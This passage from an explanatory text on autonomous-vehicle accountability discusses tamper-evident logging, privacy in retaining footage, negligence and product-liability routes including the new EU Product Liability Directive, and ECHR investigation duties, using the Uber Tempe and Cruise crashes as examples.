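| State of each monitor and guard | Which assumption failed, and when |
| Versions of the software, map and settings | Whether an expert can reproduce the decision |
| Messages to and from remote staff, with the images they saw | What the humans knew |

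All these records need a common clock, since a difference of a tenth of a second can change who or what was late. Koopman found no mention of Cruise having a methodical way to preserve the vehicle's configuration and communication logs after the crash, beyond downloading data from the car.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the record. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The device can divide its log into blocks and compute

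hₜ = hash(hₜ₋₁, blockₜ)

Each code depends on all earlier blocks, so deleting or changing a block alters every later code. If the device sends the latest code to a regulator every minute, the company can keep the footage but cannot change it without detection. The regulator cannot tell from the code whether the device recorded everything it should have.

An authentic video can still mislead. Polk concluded that the video of the Tempe collision probably did not show events accurately, and asked for an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. The NTSB's investigators visited at night and found that the streetlights lit the road well enough, although it looked dark in the video.

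Keeping good records intrudes on people's privacy. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day films 30,000 hours of street life daily, including faces, number plates and people entering clinics. Police may want this footage for cases unrelated to the car. The operator can overwrite most of it quickly. If it permanently saves two minutes around each of 500 incidents a day, it keeps about 17 hours, or 0.06% of what the fleet filmed.

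Deciding what counts as an incident cannot be left to the device alone, though. Cruise's car misclassified its collision, and a robot that blocks a ramp may log the trip as uneventful. People therefore need a way to have a recording saved, for instance by reporting the number on the robot and the time. If the company overwrites its footage after a day, someone who wakes up in hospital on the third day will be too late to request it. Keeping footage for a month would protect that person better but would expose everyone else's movements for longer. An independent custodian could reduce this conflict by holding the encrypted footage and releasing only the relevant minutes to the injured person or an investigator.

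### Routes to a remedy

An injured person and the authorities can use several legal routes, and each provides only part of a remedy.

| Route | What somebody has to show | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | A lack of reasonable care that caused the harm | Compensation, sometimes a public finding | Many claims end in private settlements |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Compensation | Covers only some kinds of damage |
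| Recall | A safety defect | Repair of the whole fleet | Gives the injured person nothing |
| Prosecution | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Punishment | Often easier against an operator than a company |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability P of the harm multiplied by its size L:

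B < P × L

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times when one of them killed Herzberg. Valuing a life at $10 million gives an expected loss of $200 a trip. If a second operator cost $15 a trip, adding one was worthwhile as long as it prevented more than 7.5% of such deaths. But an estimate based on one death is very uncertain. The true rate could be as low as a fortieth of this estimate, and then even a second operator who prevented every such death would have cost too much. Near misses, which are in the company's logs, would give a better estimate. American courts can order a company to hand over such data once a lawsuit is under way, but a claimant first needs a lawyer willing to finance the case.

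Recalls protect the public without requiring a victim to sue. Since NHTSA usually looks for a pattern of losses, a single unusual injury may not trigger a recall, although one did in Cruise's case. A recall also depends on the remedy working, and NHTSA is examining whether it does in Waymo's school bus recall.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. A claimant must show that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

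For someone hit by a robotaxi, a claim could proceed like this:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as medical records and a witness.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. It can require the company to present the data in an understandable form.
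3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the car was defective. It does the same if she shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. If the case is still too complex for her to prove, the court can presume a defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but it remains liable for defects that arise from later updates under its control, even if the original car was safe. National law may let it escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This defence would have been weak in Tempe, because Uber's operators had reported people crossing mid-block.

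Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. If a state is late, its courts have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old wording allows, but this may not let them presume a defect. A claimant therefore has to check the law of the country concerned.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A student whom police handcuff after a false alarm could claim only if he suffered such damage. Discrimination or an invasion of privacy does not count by itself, so people have to bring those claims under other laws.

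### When the state has to investigate

The right to life obliges states to investigate certain deaths whether or not the family sues. The European Court of Human Rights established this in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), after soldiers shot three people in Gibraltar. The investigation must be independent, prompt and capable of establishing the facts, with some public scrutiny and a role for the family. If police killed someone because of a false gun alert, the investigators would need the software's logs and the alert's history as well as the officers' statements.

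The court asks for less when a death results from negligence, which partly supports the insurance view. In *Calvelli and Ciglio v. Italy* (2002), about a newborn who died after alleged medical negligence, it held that civil proceedings can be enough, and it counted the parents' acceptance of a settlement against them. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), about a road accident, it still required the authorities to secure the evidence promptly. Civil proceedings can establish what happened only if the evidence still exists. After a driverless car accident, police therefore have to preserve the remote messages and the software version as well as measure the skid marks.

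The United States is not subject to that court. It has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN Human Rights Committee interprets as including a similar duty, but American courts do not enforce the covenant directly. In Tempe the NTSB still did much of what the European court would ask for, since it was independent and published its findings. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and the prosecutor who had to consider it never explained her decision.

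### Whether a formal guarantee helps the victim or the maker

If a device breaks an operational guarantee, either the property proved about its model or one of the assumptions must be false:

not G ⇒ (not Ĝ) or (not A)

A robustness guarantee can save a claimant a great deal of work. Suppose a maker has proved that its car, at 17 mph, stops for every stationary person it detects at least 6.5 metres ahead. If the log shows that the car detected the claimant at nine metres and still hit her, she doesn't need to understand the neural network to know that either the proof is wrong or one of its assumptions, such as the strength of the brakes, was false. If the car detected her only at three metres, the guarantee was not broken, and the dispute moves to whether 17 mph was a reasonable speed on that street.

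The maker can use the same proof as evidence of care, which matters most in a negligence claim. The proof counts for less under product liability, which depends on how safe the car was, however careful the maker had been. The maker also cannot reduce the safety a pedestrian may expect by writing "no rain" in a technical file, because she never agreed to the proof's assumptions. But the proof can help rebut a presumption that the car was defective if the log shows that every assumption held and the car behaved as specified.

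Probabilistic guarantees are harder for both victims and makers to use. If a system is guaranteed to succeed in 999 of 1,000 encounters, a victim cannot prove the guarantee false with one injury. The maker cannot use the guarantee to excuse the injury either, because the victim is entitled to safety regardless of the overall failure rate. Only someone with data from the whole fleet, usually a regulator, can check that rate.

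Written assumptions mostly help claimants, so makers have a reason to keep them vague. If Uber had written down that "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks", the record would have been damaging evidence against it, because it trained its operators for people who cross elsewhere. But writing it down might also have led an engineer to notice, before anyone died, that the assumption was false. Regulators could remove the advantage of vagueness by requiring companies to deposit their guarantees and assumptions before launch, and to log whether each assumption holds while the device operates.
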